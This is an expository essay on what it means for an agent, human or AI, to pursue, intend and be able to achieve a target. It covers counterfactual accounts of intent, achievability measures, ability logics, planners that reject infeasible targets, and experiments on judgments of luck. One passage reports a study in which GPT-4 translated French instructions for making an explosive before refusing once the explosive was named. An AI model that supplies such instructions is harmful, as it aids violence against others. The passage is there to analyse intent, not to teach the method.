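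Ward and colleagues think that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner went wrong at the first link. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from much the same idea as they do. Roughly, someone intends an outcome of an action if they would not have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use this idea to define intending to influence a variable, such as whether somebody watches a video. For an agent to intend a particular value of the variable, they also require that the value be possible under the agent's policy and that no other possible value be better for the agent. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) restates their framework with "possible" meaning that the agent gives the value a probability above zero.

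Ward and colleagues apply this to an algorithm that recommends videos and earns utility from the time people spend watching. It can show a user something that suits her taste or something addictive. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running. This is the best outcome for the algorithm, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. Because it does influence whether people watch, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends the watching that happens while the user is asleep. The definition also implies that the algorithm does not intend the ordinary watching it chose the videos to produce, because that isn't the best outcome. Both implications are wrong, and they arise because the definition requires the agent to influence the variable but picks out the intended value by how good it is, without requiring the agent to influence that value.

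Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, require by definition that the variable an agent aims at be causally downstream of the variable it acts on. In their example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar in the lungs. If removing the pleasure would change how much someone smokes but removing the tar would not, the person smokes for pleasure. They don't assume that the agent is rational, so their method could also find that someone smokes to damage his lungs. They do assume that the agent knows the true causal structure of its situation, and they acknowledge that their model therefore excludes agents that are wrong about what their actions can achieve.

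### When every policy is equally good

The best argument I know of for requiring that an agent be able to influence its target has four premises, and it does not depend on the details of any formal system.

1. An agent that pursues a target prefers, other things being equal, policies that make the target more likely to policies that make it less likely.
2. If the agent has no influence on the target, then the target is equally likely under every policy open to the agent.
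3. In that case, pursuing the target gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another, so the attribution is compatible with anything it might do.
4. An attribution that is compatible with anything the agent might do does not tell us what it is pursuing.

An agent therefore cannot pursue a target it has no influence on. If P(T | π) = c for every policy π, where T is the target, then every policy makes T as likely as any policy can make it, whether c is 0, 1 or something in between. The argument so covers both of Rajcic and Søgaard's mice, the one without cheese and the one with the black hole. Ward and colleagues prove a version of it for their own definition, showing that an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome in circumstances where the outcome would be the same under every policy.

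The argument explains why the football supporter isn't pursuing a victory and why nobody pursues the sunrise. It also implies that if Suzy knows Billy will throw if she doesn't, wanting the bottle broken cannot explain why she throws. We would look for a target that does depend on her, such as being the one who breaks it.

However, it does not support the stricter requirement that the agent be able to achieve the target. A 5% chance of success is enough to make pressing the top button better than pressing any other. Similarly, a Go player who nearly always loses still has better and worse moves. Ward and colleagues summarise Ashton's legal argument for the same conclusion, which is that if unlikely results could not be intended, people could attempt crimes with little chance of success without being guilty of intending them. This conclusion doesn't depend on how an observer would establish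 that an agent has an ability.

The main reply to the argument is that agents act on their own beliefs, which may be false. Suppose the robot can reach the top button, but somebody has cut the wire behind it. Every policy now gives the same chance of a delivery to the sixth floor. But the robot still presses the top button when the number on the label is six and the third button when it is three. If it can learn that the wire is cut, it may stop pressing the button and look for stairs. The claim that it is pursuing the sixth floor rules out plenty of behaviour, such as pressing the third button or parking in the lobby.

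This reply seems right to me as far as it goes,

 and it calls for a change to premise 1. What an agent prefers are policies that make the target more likely *by its own lights*. The argument then shows that the agent must take itself to have some influence, whether or not it has any. Ward and colleagues' definition already works this way, since the diagram represents the agent's own view of the world. They illustrate it with a well-known case from the philosophy of action. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, becomes so nervous that he loses control of the car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis had all the influence anyone could need over his uncle's death. He did not intend to kill him in that way, because he had no idea that the man in the road was his uncle.

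If we take an agent's beliefs into account, any behaviour fits any target, provided the belief is strange enough. A robot that never leaves the lobby could be pursuing the sixth floor if it believes that parcels float upwards when left alone. To rule this out, the engineers need evidence of the robot's beliefs that doesn't come from the behaviour they want to explain. They have some in the case of the cut wire, because on all the lower floors, pressing the button that matched the label took the robot to that floor.

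Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version of their test that does not depend on the agent's beliefs. The experimenter makes the outcome happen and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They conclude that the CoinRun agent did not intend to get the coin, because it ran on even when the coin was directly in front of it. They also told GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to make a user say "banana" once. GPT-4 dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana first, but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

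The behavioural test provably agrees with the original only for an agent that does as well as possible under every change to its environment and switches policy only when it gains by doing so. Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models fit that description, and in one of their examples the test may give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, because it stopped helping once he already knew. But naming the explosive may also have changed what the model believed, by revealing what the instructions were for, or what it wanted, by making it weigh harmlessness more heavily.

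### Four difficult cases

Donald Davidson described a man who is making ten carbon copies as he writes. He may be making them intentionally, but he doesn't know whether he is pressing hard enough to mark the last sheet. In Davidson's words, "all he knows is that he is trying." If the tenth copy usually comes out blank, he lacks the ability in the table's sense, but he has influence, because pressing harder makes a mark on it more likely.

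The carbon copier is mainly a problem for philosophers who think that intending to do something involves believing you will do it. Some of them answer that the man intends only to *try* to make ten copies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether someone who tries and fails has really done all he intended. Others say the man knows he is making ten copies, since a person can be in the middle of making something he never finishes. Nobody in this dispute denies that he is trying, so his case counts against requiring either ability or confidence for pursuit.

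Bratman imagines a player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, guiding a missile towards a target in each. The games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, and she knows this. She plays both anyway, because that gives her a better chance of hitting one. If each hand has a 25% chance of success when she plays both, and concentrating on a single game would raise its chance to only 30%, then playing both is clearly sensible, because it gives her a 50% chance of hitting a target.

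She has influence on each target and knows that each is possible, but she also knows that she can't hit both. If pursuing two targets meant pursuing their combination, she would fail even the most lenient requirement in the table despite behaving sensibly. Bratman concludes that she does not intend to hit either target, because intentions have to be consistent with what one believes. In his account, she intends to try for each target and "endeavours" to hit it. Hugh McCann objected that this multiplies states that are very like intentions. Alternatively, one could say that she intends to hit each target and that a good reason can outweigh the demand for consistency.

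Ward and colleagues' definition gives a plausible answer, though they do not discuss the game. If she values hitting one target or the other, she intentionally hits the left one when her left hand succeeds and the right one when her right hand does. She never intentionally hits both, because her hands never both succeed. An agent can pursue each of two targets without pursuing the pair, so we have to ask whether each target is achievable on its own.

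The search for a proof that does not exist is the clearest counterexample to any requirement that an agent actually be able to achieve or influence what it pursues. For some two thousand years, mathematicians tried to derive Euclid's postulate about parallel lines from his other axioms. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians showed that no such derivation exists, so nothing anyone did could have produced one. The earlier mathematicians were still pursuing a proof, even though by KARO's definition they had only a wish. Anyone who wanted to predict which arguments they would examine, or what would make them celebrate, had to know they were pursuing it.

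The example is also a problem for Cohen and Levesque, even though they meant their requirement to be weak. In their logic, an agent believes whatever holds in all the courses of events compatible with its beliefs. A logically impossible proof occurs in none of them, so the logic implies that the mathematicians believed all along that they would never find it. This is a familiar defect, in which a logic implies that agents know every logical truth. A causal diagram of the kind Ward and colleagues use avoids it, because the diagram can include a variable for finding a proof, with whatever probabilities the mathematicians would have given.

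The philosopher Kirk Ludwig goes further in *Impossible Doings* (1992), arguing that someone can intend to do a thing even while believing that there is no chance of succeeding. This contradicts Davidson's claim that nobody can intend what he believes to be impossible. The driver in the table is an example. She is certain that the battery is dead, but she turns the key because her passenger begs her to start the car. If the engine starts after all, she seems to have started it intentionally, since she did what one does to start a car and it worked in the usual way.

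Even if Ludwig is right about intending, the driver is a doubtful example of pursuit. She believes that turning the key makes the engine no more likely to start than folding her arms would. The goal of starting the car therefore cannot explain why she turns the key, but the goal of satisfying her passenger can. One could test this by having the passenger leave. If she keeps turning the key, she was probably less certain than she claimed that it wouldn't work, and even a very small chance of starting the car would give her a reason to try.

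In a learned agent, it may be unclear which component's certainty counts. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates of future reward did not match where the actor was heading. A robot with similar components might have a critic that predicts no reward from pressing the top button and an actor that presses it every time. Even if the critic's estimate suggests that the robot believes it cannot reach the sixth floor, this does not show that the robot isn't pursuing it, because the estimate may have no effect on what the robot does after training. Only beliefs that affect which policy the agent follows matter to the argument from equally good policies.

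### Making the target true in the wrong way

So far, an agent has counted as achieving a target if it brings about the outcome that describes the target. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that this is a mistake for desires. Philosophers commonly assume that if someone wants p, where p is a statement such as "I drink milk", she has a desire that is satisfied in exactly the situations in which p is true. Their counterexample is Millie, who is eating a biscuit and wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there.

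Their argument has three premises. If Millie had a desire that drinking any kind of milk would satisfy, she would be disposed to do whatever she believed would result in her drinking milk. She does want to drink milk. But she is not disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes it is the only milk available. It follows that she wants to drink milk without having a desire that any milk would satisfy.

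Grant and Phillips-Brown accept that Millie wants *fresh* milk, but they think that what she said was also true, and that she wasn't just speaking loosely. Somebody who lives just outside Paris and says that she lives in Paris is speaking loosely, and she has to take it back when pressed, whereas Millie doesn't.

Another objection is that Millie is disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but a stronger desire not to be sick holds her back. Grant and Phillips-Brown answer this with a second example. Trina wants to have a tree planted in her garden by the end of the day, to block the view of her neighbour's full-size copy of Michelangelo's *David*. The only trees she can get are bonsais. If somebody offered to plant one for her at no cost or trouble, she would not care either way. No competing desire is holding her back, and she still isn't disposed to have a bonsai planted.

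Their argument relies on what people are disposed to do, so it extends to machines, even for readers who would rather not speak of a robot's desires. Suppose the lift is out of order, but the robot could use a spring to fire a parcel up the shaft to the sixth floor, crushing the parcel. The robot can make "the parcel is on the sixth floor" true. If it doesn't use the spring, that doesn't show indifference to the delivery, just as Millie's behaviour doesn't show indifference to milk. Being able to use the spring also doesn't show that the robot can achieve what it is pursuing, which may require a working lift.

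The same problem affects Ward and colleagues' test, in which somebody guarantees the outcome and watches whether the agent's behavior changes. If a crushed parcel arrives on the sixth floor and the robot, carrying an intact one, keeps pressing the button, the engineers may have guaranteed the wrong version of the outcome. Every parcel the robot delivered to the lower floors arrived intact, so we cannot tell from its record whether a crushed one would have been enough.

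## How achievability is defined and established

A definition of achievability has to name the set of policies it covers. Whether a robot can get a parcel to the sixth floor, for example, depends on which policies count as available to it. The firm that built its arm might count every movement the arm and wheels can make, while the engineers might count only what the robot could choose to do given what it can detect. A clerk waiting upstairs cares only about what the robot will in fact do.

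Let T be the target, s the agent's situation and Π the set of allowed policies. The *achievability* of T is the highest probability of reaching T that any policy in the set gives:

Ach(T; s, Π) = max P(T | π, s), over all π in Π.

Allowing more policies can raise this number but never lower it. A policy also covers the agent's later actions, so the number is calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep following it. Any deadline belongs in the description of T.

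In the building with the busy lift, no policy can do better than driving in and pressing the top button, so all three people would arrive at 0.045. They would give different answers for a lock with a four-digit code. If every sequence of key presses counts as a policy, the achievability of opening the lock on the first try is 1, because one of the 10,000 codes opens it. An agent with no information about the code cannot pick out the right sequence, so its first try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the lock. If it enters a different code each time, its chance of having opened the lock after k tries is k/10,000, which is 1 in 2 after 5,000 tries.

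With c for the code, the two calculations for a single try are

average over c of [max over π of P(open | π, c)] = 1

max over π of [average over c of P(open | π, c)] = 1/10,000.

They differ only in whether one chooses the policy after learning the code or before.

The agent's present policy can do worse than its knowledge allows. If it always enters 0000, its chance of opening the lock is still 1 in 10,000 after 5,000 tries. If it picks a code at random each time, forgetting its earlier guesses, its chance after 5,000 tries is about 39%, compared with 50% if it never repeats a code. Which of these numbers matters depends on why someone is asking. A bank buying the lock wants to know how likely a thief without the code is to open it. A locksmith who suspects that the bolt has rusted wants to know whether any code still works.

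### Having a winning strategy and knowing one

Computer scientists who study *strategic ability* make a similar distinction without using probabilities. In alternating-time temporal logic, or ATL, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy to achieve φ. If they cannot observe everything, their strategies have to be *uniform*. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) defines this for a strategy σ that picks an action for every possible history h:

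if h ∼ᵢ h′, then σ(h) = σ(h′),

where h ∼ᵢ h′ means that agent i cannot tell the two histories apart. A robot that cannot detect a cut wire, for instance, cannot follow the strategy "press the button if the wire is intact, and otherwise look for a ramp".

An agent that doesn't know the code can still count as able to open the lock, even if its strategy must be uniform. "Enter 4815" is uniform because it is the same whatever the code is, and it works if the code happens to be 4815. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) therefore distinguishes *objective* ability, which requires a strategy that wins from the actual state, from *subjective* ability, which requires a single strategy that wins from every state the agent considers possible. A bridge player, for example, wants subjective ability, a plan that works against any hand the opponents might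 hold.

*Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) draws a related distinction based on knowledge. An agent has an ability *de dicto* if it knows that some winning strategy exists, even if it doesn't know which. It has the ability *de re* if it knows of a particular strategy that will win. Someone with one try at the lock can open it only de dicto, because she knows that one of the codes must work but not which one. With 10,000 tries she can open it de re, even though she has learned nothing more about the code, because she knows that trying every code in order will work.

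In these logics, an agent either has a strategy that is sure to win or does not. With 9,999 tries she still has no such strategy, so she counts as no more able than someone with one try. Learned agents can rarely guarantee an outcome, so their probability of success is usually more informative.

### Kenny's darts and cards

A probability alone does not establish whether the agent *can* open the lock. One proposal, which philosophers call the modal analysis of ability, is that an agent can do whatever is possible for it given certain facts about it and its surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the best-known critic of this analysis is Anthony Kenny, who proposed two counterexamples in the 1970s.

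Kenny's first example is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life. He did it, so it was possible, but he lacks the ability to hit the bull. In *Ability and Possibility*, Schwarz (2020) traces many of the problems of the modal analysis to the fact that it counts even an accident as proof of ability.

Kenny's other example is someone who can draw a card from a pack on request. She has the ability to draw a red or black card, but neither the ability to draw a red one nor the ability to draw a black one. Possibility differs from ability here, because if it is possible that she will draw a red or black card, then either it is possible that she will draw a red one or it is possible that she will draw a black one.

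Logicians can accommodate the darts player by adopting a weaker logic, in which doing something doesn't imply being able to do it. This doesn't help with the cards, because the principle about "or" holds even in the weakest standard modal logic. Mark Brown replied in 1988 by considering all the ways each of an agent's options might turn out. Roughly, the agent is able to do something if one of her options leads to it in every case. Drawing a card always produces a red or black card, but only sometimes a red one.

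Achievability handles the two examples in much the same way. Suppose being able to do something means having a policy that one could choose given what one knows and that works at least nine times in ten. The woman with the cards gets a red or black card with probability 1, a red one with probability ½ and a black one with probability ½, so she is able to do only the first. By the same standard, the darts player is not able to hit the bull. Kenny's examples are good evidence that ability requires more than a nonzero probability of success, but they don't show that ability is unrelated to probability.

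Nine in ten is an arbitrary cut-off, and no single cut-off would suit every task. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) point out in *Agentive Modals* that we may truly say Stephen Curry can make a difficult basketball shot even if he misses most shots like it. For a general claim like this, they require only that he be able to make such a shot in a suitable proportion of normal cases, and for a hard shot, about half may be enough. Their account of what an agent can do on a particular occasion does not include a success rate. They propose that she can do something on that occasion if there is a "practically available" action such that she would do that thing if she tried the action. An action is normally available in this sense only if she knows that it is a way of getting the result.

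Mandelkern and colleagues illustrate this with a case much like the lock. A plane is falling, and one of a hundred buttons turns on the autopilot, while the others ignite the fuel. The crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and Lizzie says that she can, though she has no idea which button it is. The crew would be right to fault her for saying so. But a bystander who knew the right button could truly say that she can, since she only has to push the seventh one. They conclude that "can" has a subjective reading, relative to what the agent knows, and an objective one, relative to the facts.

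Even the objective reading does not allow every movement that a body could make. Suppose an expert darts player and a small child are both using heavier darts than usual without knowing it. In the objective sense, the expert can hit the bullseye, because he only has to compensate for the weight, but the child cannot. Some movement of her arm would presumably send the dart into the bullseye, so if all policies were allowed, the bullseye might be as achievable for her as for the expert. But she lacks skill, which she can't gain just by being told a fact. A robot arm can likewise have all the joints it needs to put a lid on a box but no training in how to use them.

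The encyclopedia's main objection to this account is that it does not fully explain "practically available", which is itself a notion of what an agent is able to do. Mandelkern and colleagues accept that they are clarifying the idea of ability rather than reducing it to something else.

They offer two replies to Kenny's card example. The first concerns someone about to draw a single card. It is clearly true that she can draw a red one or a black one, but "she can draw a red one" and "she can draw a black one" may both be neither clearly true nor clearly false. The second concerns drawing cards in general. She can normally draw a red or black card, but it is not true that she can normally draw a red one, or that she can normally draw a black one.

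A different example in *Abilities and Success* (Boylan, 2019) casts doubt on the first reply. A bad darts player never misses the board, but he often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top half when he aims for the bottom. Before he throws, it doesn't seem true even that either he can hit the top half or he can hit the bottom half. But he is going to hit one of them, so if doing something proved that one could do it, this claim would have to be true. If the board were divided into a million numbered regions, the same reasoning would imply that there is a particular region he can hit, which is very hard to believe.

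But after a bad player hits a fluke bullseye, it is hard to deny that he was able to hit it on that throw, and "I can't hit it, but I will" sounds incoherent. Boylan explains both sets of intuitions by proposing that someone can do a thing if one of the actions open to her settles that she will do it. Before the throw, nothing the bad player could do settles where the dart will land, so the claim that he can hit the bullseye is neither true nor false. Once the dart has landed, we talk as though the result had been settled all along, and we accept that he was able to hit it. If Boylan is right, someone who sees an agent succeed can conclude that it was able to succeed on that attempt, but needs other evidence about whether it can succeed on the next.

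### What each kind of evidence proves

Suppose the robot delivers one parcel to the sixth floor. This *demonstration* proves that the policy it had at the time could lead to a delivery from where it started. It doesn't prove that the robot made any difference, since the lift may have gone up because somebody upstairs called it. It is also weak evidence about how often the robot would succeed. Even if this was its only attempt, the engineers could be 95% confident only that its chance of success per trip is at least 5%, because a robot with a 5% chance would succeed on its first trip one time in twenty.

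How much another agent's success proves depends on how similar the two agents are. If a second robot with the same arm and sensors makes the delivery, then some policy would get the first robot upstairs too, and the engineers might be able to copy that policy to it. But the first robot may not have such a policy yet. If the second robot has a longer arm or a key card, its success proves only that the delivery is possible for some agent.

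A proof or an exhaustive search can establish that a target is out of reach, but a particular agent's record of successes and failures normally can't. A locksmith who has entered all 10,000 codes without opening the lock knows that it is broken, provided that the keypad registered every press and nobody changed the code during the search. An exhaustive search isn't always practical, though, and some questions about strategies can't be settled by any general method. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) notes that no algorithm can decide every question about what groups of more than three agents can achieve if the agents observe only part of their situation but remember everything they have observed.

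A proof also applies only to the situation as described. This did not limit the proof that the parallel postulate cannot be derived from Euclid's other axioms, because those axioms fully define the problem. But if an engineer uses a floor plan to prove that the robot cannot reach the sixth floor, the proof applies to the actual building only if the plan is accurate.

A *model of the environment* lets people estimate the chance of a success that nobody has seen. The robot's 0.045, for instance, is the product of two chances that someone could measure separately without seeing a complete delivery. But errors in those chances multiply too. If the lift goes to the top on 2% of attempts instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.018. Any step that nobody has observed, such as getting through a door on the sixth floor, has to go into the model as a guess.

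That leaves *repeated trials*. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures and no successes, set this to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The result is a 95% upper bound, meaning that if the true chance of success were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true chance is below the bound also depends on how likely success seemed before the trials began, so it need not be 95%.

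After 100 failures, the bound is about 3%. For the robot's twenty failed trips, the bound is 13.9%, about three times the 4.5% that the best possible policy achieves in that building. The robot would have to fail 66 times in a row before the engineers could rule out 4.5% at this level of confidence. They would need about 30,000 failures to rule out a chance of 1 in 10,000, and no finite number of failures would bring the bound to 0.

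The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of an agent that tries the lock's codes in order. After 9,999 failures, 3/n gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the chance of success, but the next try is certain to work. The calculation also assumes that the chance of success stays the same. After the robot arm's first 15,000 failures with the peg, the formula would have given a bound of 0.02%. This would have been a poor guide because the arm's policy was still changing, and it first succeeded less than a thousand trials later.

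Trials also measure only the policy the agent is following. If the robot presses the third button a hundred times, we learn nothing from its failures about what would happen if it pressed the sixth. We also can't tell from the number of failures alone which button it pressed.

### Competence relative to the best possible agent

An agent can fail nearly every time and still be doing as well as anyone could. A definition of competence ought to allow for this, and the one that Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, adopt does so by comparing an agent with the best possible one. An agent with *failure rate* δ satisfies

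P(τ ⊨ ψ | π, s₀) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P(τ ⊨ ψ | π′, s₀), over all policies π′,

for every goal ψ up to a stated depth. Here s₀ is the starting state, τ is the course of events that follows, and τ ⊨ ψ means that the goal is met. The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals that the agent has to achieve in order. If there are alternative ways of meeting the goal, the longest one counts. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and alert her.

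By this definition, the delivery robot that always presses the top button has a failure rate of 0 for the sixth floor, even though it succeeds on only 4.5% of trips. A robot that sets out on only half its trips would succeed 2.25% of the time, so its failure rate would be 0.5.

If the goal is impossible, the maximum is 0, so the right-hand side is 0 whatever δ is. Every policy then meets the requirement, including that of a robot that stays parked in the lobby. An agent therefore can't fail the requirement by failing to do the impossible, but meeting it is no evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal.

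Richens and colleagues assume that every state of the environment can be reached from every other, which rules out many impossible goals. Most of the remaining impossible goals involve timing, such as being on the sixth floor one step after leaving the lobby. The assumption doesn't hold in a building where crushed parcels stay crushed, because the state in which they were intact can't be reached again.

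The best possible agent in this comparison already knows how the environment works. With the lock, it enters the right code at once. An agent that doesn't know the code has 1/10,000 of that chance on a single try, so its failure rate is 0.9999. To get close to the best possible agent on many goals, an agent has to learn a good deal about its environment, and the main theorem of Richens and colleagues makes this precise. They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy, by giving it a series of choices between two incompatible sub-goals. Because the agent has to do nearly as well as possible, its choices reveal which sub-goal has the better chance. If P is the true probability of a transition and n the maximum depth, the error in the recovered value is at most

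√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an agent that handles goals of up to 101 sub-goals with a failure rate of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 for a transition with probability 0.5. For the lift, which goes to the top with probability 0.05, the error could be 0.044, almost as large as the probability itself. Richens and colleagues accept that such an agent need not have learned about rare transitions. So an agent could be quite competent in general without having learned much about a target that it could reach only by rare luck.

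Other researchers measure achievability without considering the best possible agent. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) measures how capable a person is of attaining a goal by the probability that she would attain it if she pursued it in the way a given model predicts. The paper compares this measure with *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions could influence future states and takes a maximum over all the policies open to the agent.

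The two measures can give very different results if somebody rewires the controls. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine a man in a lift with two buttons, each of which takes him to the floor marked on the other. He could reach either floor, but if he trusts the labels he will never reach the one he wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that scrambling an interface like this can reduce the chance of attaining each goal to zero without changing how much an observer can learn about the person's goal from the outcome. If the man ended up in the basement, an observer who knew about the wiring could infer that he wanted the ground floor.

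### Planners that reject impossible targets

Some AI planners use a learned model to generate states that might be worth reaching, then plan how to reach them. These planners need to estimate, while running, whether each target is achievable. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when the model generates a state that the agent cannot reach.

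Their measure, the *τ-feasibility* of a target g, is the probability that an agent following policy π from state s reaches g within τ steps. The target is τ-infeasible if this probability is 0. The same target can be feasible for one policy and infeasible for another.

Planners were tested in a grid game in which the agent has to find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. Some of the suggested targets were permanently infeasible because they weren't states of the game at all, such as a picture of the grid with no agent in it. Others were temporarily infeasible. For example, the agent can't drop the sword, so once it has picked it up, it can't return to a state without it. One planner's model suggested impossible states about 3% of the time and real but unreachable ones about 5%. Planners sometimes chose such targets and made plans that relied on reaching them.

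Zhao and colleagues added a *feasibility evaluator*, a small neural network that learns by watching the agent. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares it to a firewall. The evaluator estimates D with the rule

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where s′ is the state that follows s. The estimate for s′ is 0 if s′ meets the target and infinite if the game ends there without meeting it. For a target that the agent never reaches, the estimate keeps growing, so nobody has to label any targets as impossible.

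The difficult part was choosing what to train the evaluator on. A common method, *hindsight relabelling*, treats a state that the agent happened to reach as if it had been the target. An evaluator trained only on such examples gets no examples of targets that the agent cannot reach, so it may rate impossible targets as feasible. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained it on targets generated by the planner's own model and on states from other rounds of the game. For example, if the agent found the shield first in one round and the sword first in another, the evaluator could learn that "shield but no sword" is a real state that an agent already carrying the sword cannot reach.

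With the evaluator, the planner Skipper made much smaller errors about both kinds of infeasible target and relied on those targets less often. After training on 50 levels, it did better on new ones. Two other planners, LEAP and Dyna, also improved. This is good evidence for the method in small grid worlds, where Zhao and colleagues could calculate exactly which targets were reachable and check the evaluator's output. Nobody can calculate this for most of the plans an agent might make in an office building.

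The evaluator in these experiments also sorted its estimates into only 16 bins, so a target that takes much longer than 16 steps would end up in the same bin as one the agent never reaches. Targets that the agent reaches only rarely are likely to cause a similar problem. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, the sixth floor is feasible, given enough time, for a robot that gets there on 4.5% of trips. But an evaluator that had data from only the twenty failed trips would probably rate it as infeasible. The robot would then stop trying to reach the sixth floor and, unless it got there by chance, would never collect the evidence to correct the mistake.

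## The marksman problem

Someone watching a man shoot at a rifle range can see where his bullets land, but that depends on both what he is aiming at and whether he can hit it. A hole in the bullseye may come from a good shot or a lucky bad one, and a hole beside it may come from someone who missed the bullseye or someone who wasn't aiming at it. The *marksman problem* is the difficulty of working out both aim and ability from the holes alone. The same problem arises with the robot's log, which records where each trip ended but not where the robot was heading.

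### A hit without skill

Jake is an expert marksman who wants to win a rifle contest. He aims at the bull's-eye, fires and hits it. Mike also wants to win, but he is a poor shot. His hand slips on the barrel and his shot goes wild, but by luck it hits the bull's-eye. Most people say that Jake hit the bull's-eye intentionally but are reluctant to say the same of Mike.

In *Luck and intentional action*, the psychologist Tadeg Quillien tries to explain this by hypothesizing that people call an outcome intentional to the extent that they think the agent's desire for it caused it. They regard something as a strong cause if the outcome would not have happened without it and if it would still have led to the outcome in slightly different circumstances. Mike would not have hit the bull if he had not wanted to, because he would not have fired. But he could easily have wanted to hit it just as much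 and missed, so his desire seems a weak cause.

This hypothesis has two main rivals. Carlotta Pavese and Paul Henne hold that people look for know-how, which Mike lacks. Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, report experiments in which being right by luck seemed to undermine both know-how and intentional action. Ericson, Denison and colleagues (2023), in *Probability and intentional action*, hold instead that people look at whether the agent did something to raise the odds of the outcome.

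Skill cannot be the whole explanation, because the odds of success affect people's judgments even where skill is irrelevant. In five experiments with 1,410 participants, Ericson and colleagues described a girl who wants a certain kind of gumball from a machine. When there was only one machine, people were more likely to say that she got the gumball intentionally if the odds were good, though even then they were lukewarm. They agreed more strongly if she had chosen a machine with good odds over one with poor odds.

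The agent's confidence doesn't fully explain people's judgments either. Alfred Mele and Fiery Cushman told people about Earl, an excellent bowler who believes that the pins in front of him are made of stone and that he has almost no chance of knocking them down. They are ordinary pins, and he knocks them down easily. Most people said that he did so intentionally. In a converse case from Ericson and colleagues, a girl wrongly believes that a gumball machine holds mostly tasty gumballs and happens to get one of the few tasty ones. Most participants denied that she got it intentionally.

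Pavese and Henne describe a case in which good odds are not enough to make an action intentional. A game show contestant presses a button that supposedly opens one of ten doors at random, and there is a car behind door three. Unknown to her, somebody has rigged the button so that it always opens door three. People denied that she opened that door intentionally, which fits the know-how view, since she didn't know how to open it. Quillien tentatively suggests that people treat the rigging as abnormal and imagine how the game would have gone without it.

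He tested his hypothesis in three studies. People rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the agent had brought about the outcome intentionally, that the outcome happened because the agent wanted it to, that the agent knew how to bring it about, and that the agent's action had made it more likely.

In the first study, 198 people read four stories that the philosopher Joshua Knobe had published in 2003. Two were about a rifle contest, and in the other two a man shoots his aunt for her money. In each pair, one shooter was an expert and the other a poor shot who got lucky. The second study, with 673 people, used pairs of events that always occur together. Joan pulls a lever that sends a lethal arrow down one of ten paths at random, hoping to kill Bill, who is on path eight. Sally presses a button to draw a ball at random, and wins a car if it is green. Some participants rated killing Bill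 or winning the car, and others rated sending the arrow down path eight or drawing a green ball.

In the third study, Liz wants a green gumball and presses the button for a container of mostly green ones. She either knows what the buttons do or chooses at random, and the machine either works properly or malfunctions and draws from a container of mostly purple gumballs. She always gets a green one. Quillien excluded 56 of the 198 participants because they failed a comprehension question, which left 142.

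| Comparison | "Did it intentionally" | "Happened because the agent wanted it" |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and poor shot | 6.65 and 5.19 | 6.56 and 5.35 |
| Joan kills Bill, and sends the arrow down path eight | 6.01 and 2.62 | 5.39 and 2.68 |
| Sally wins the car, and gets a green ball | 2.70 and 2.20 | 2.22 and 2.20 |
| Liz knows what the buttons do, and does not | 4.88 and 2.91 | 4.50 and 2.96 |
| The machine works properly, and makes a mistake | 4.65 and 3.14 | 4.25 and 3.21 |

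The two sets of ratings usually rise and fall together. The figures for the shooters are averages over the contest case and the aunt case, and skill mattered much less in the aunt case. That may be because people see immoral desires as stronger causes, or because an aunt is easier to hit than a bull's-eye.

Joan's case shows how the hypothesis applies to events that cannot happen separately. If she had not wanted to kill Bill, she would have left the lever alone and he would have lived. But if she had wanted the arrow to go down path three instead of path eight, she would still have pulled the lever, and the arrow might have gone down path eight anyway. Sally's case fits the hypothesis less well. People thought it slightly more intentional that she won the car than that she got the green ball, but they saw no difference in how much her desire had caused each.

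The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from the gumball experiment. Quillien predicted that the machine's mistake would matter more when Liz knew what the buttons did, because otherwise her desire had little to do with which one she pressed. He found this pattern in people's judgments of both intention and causation, but not in their ratings of her know-how or of the change in probability.

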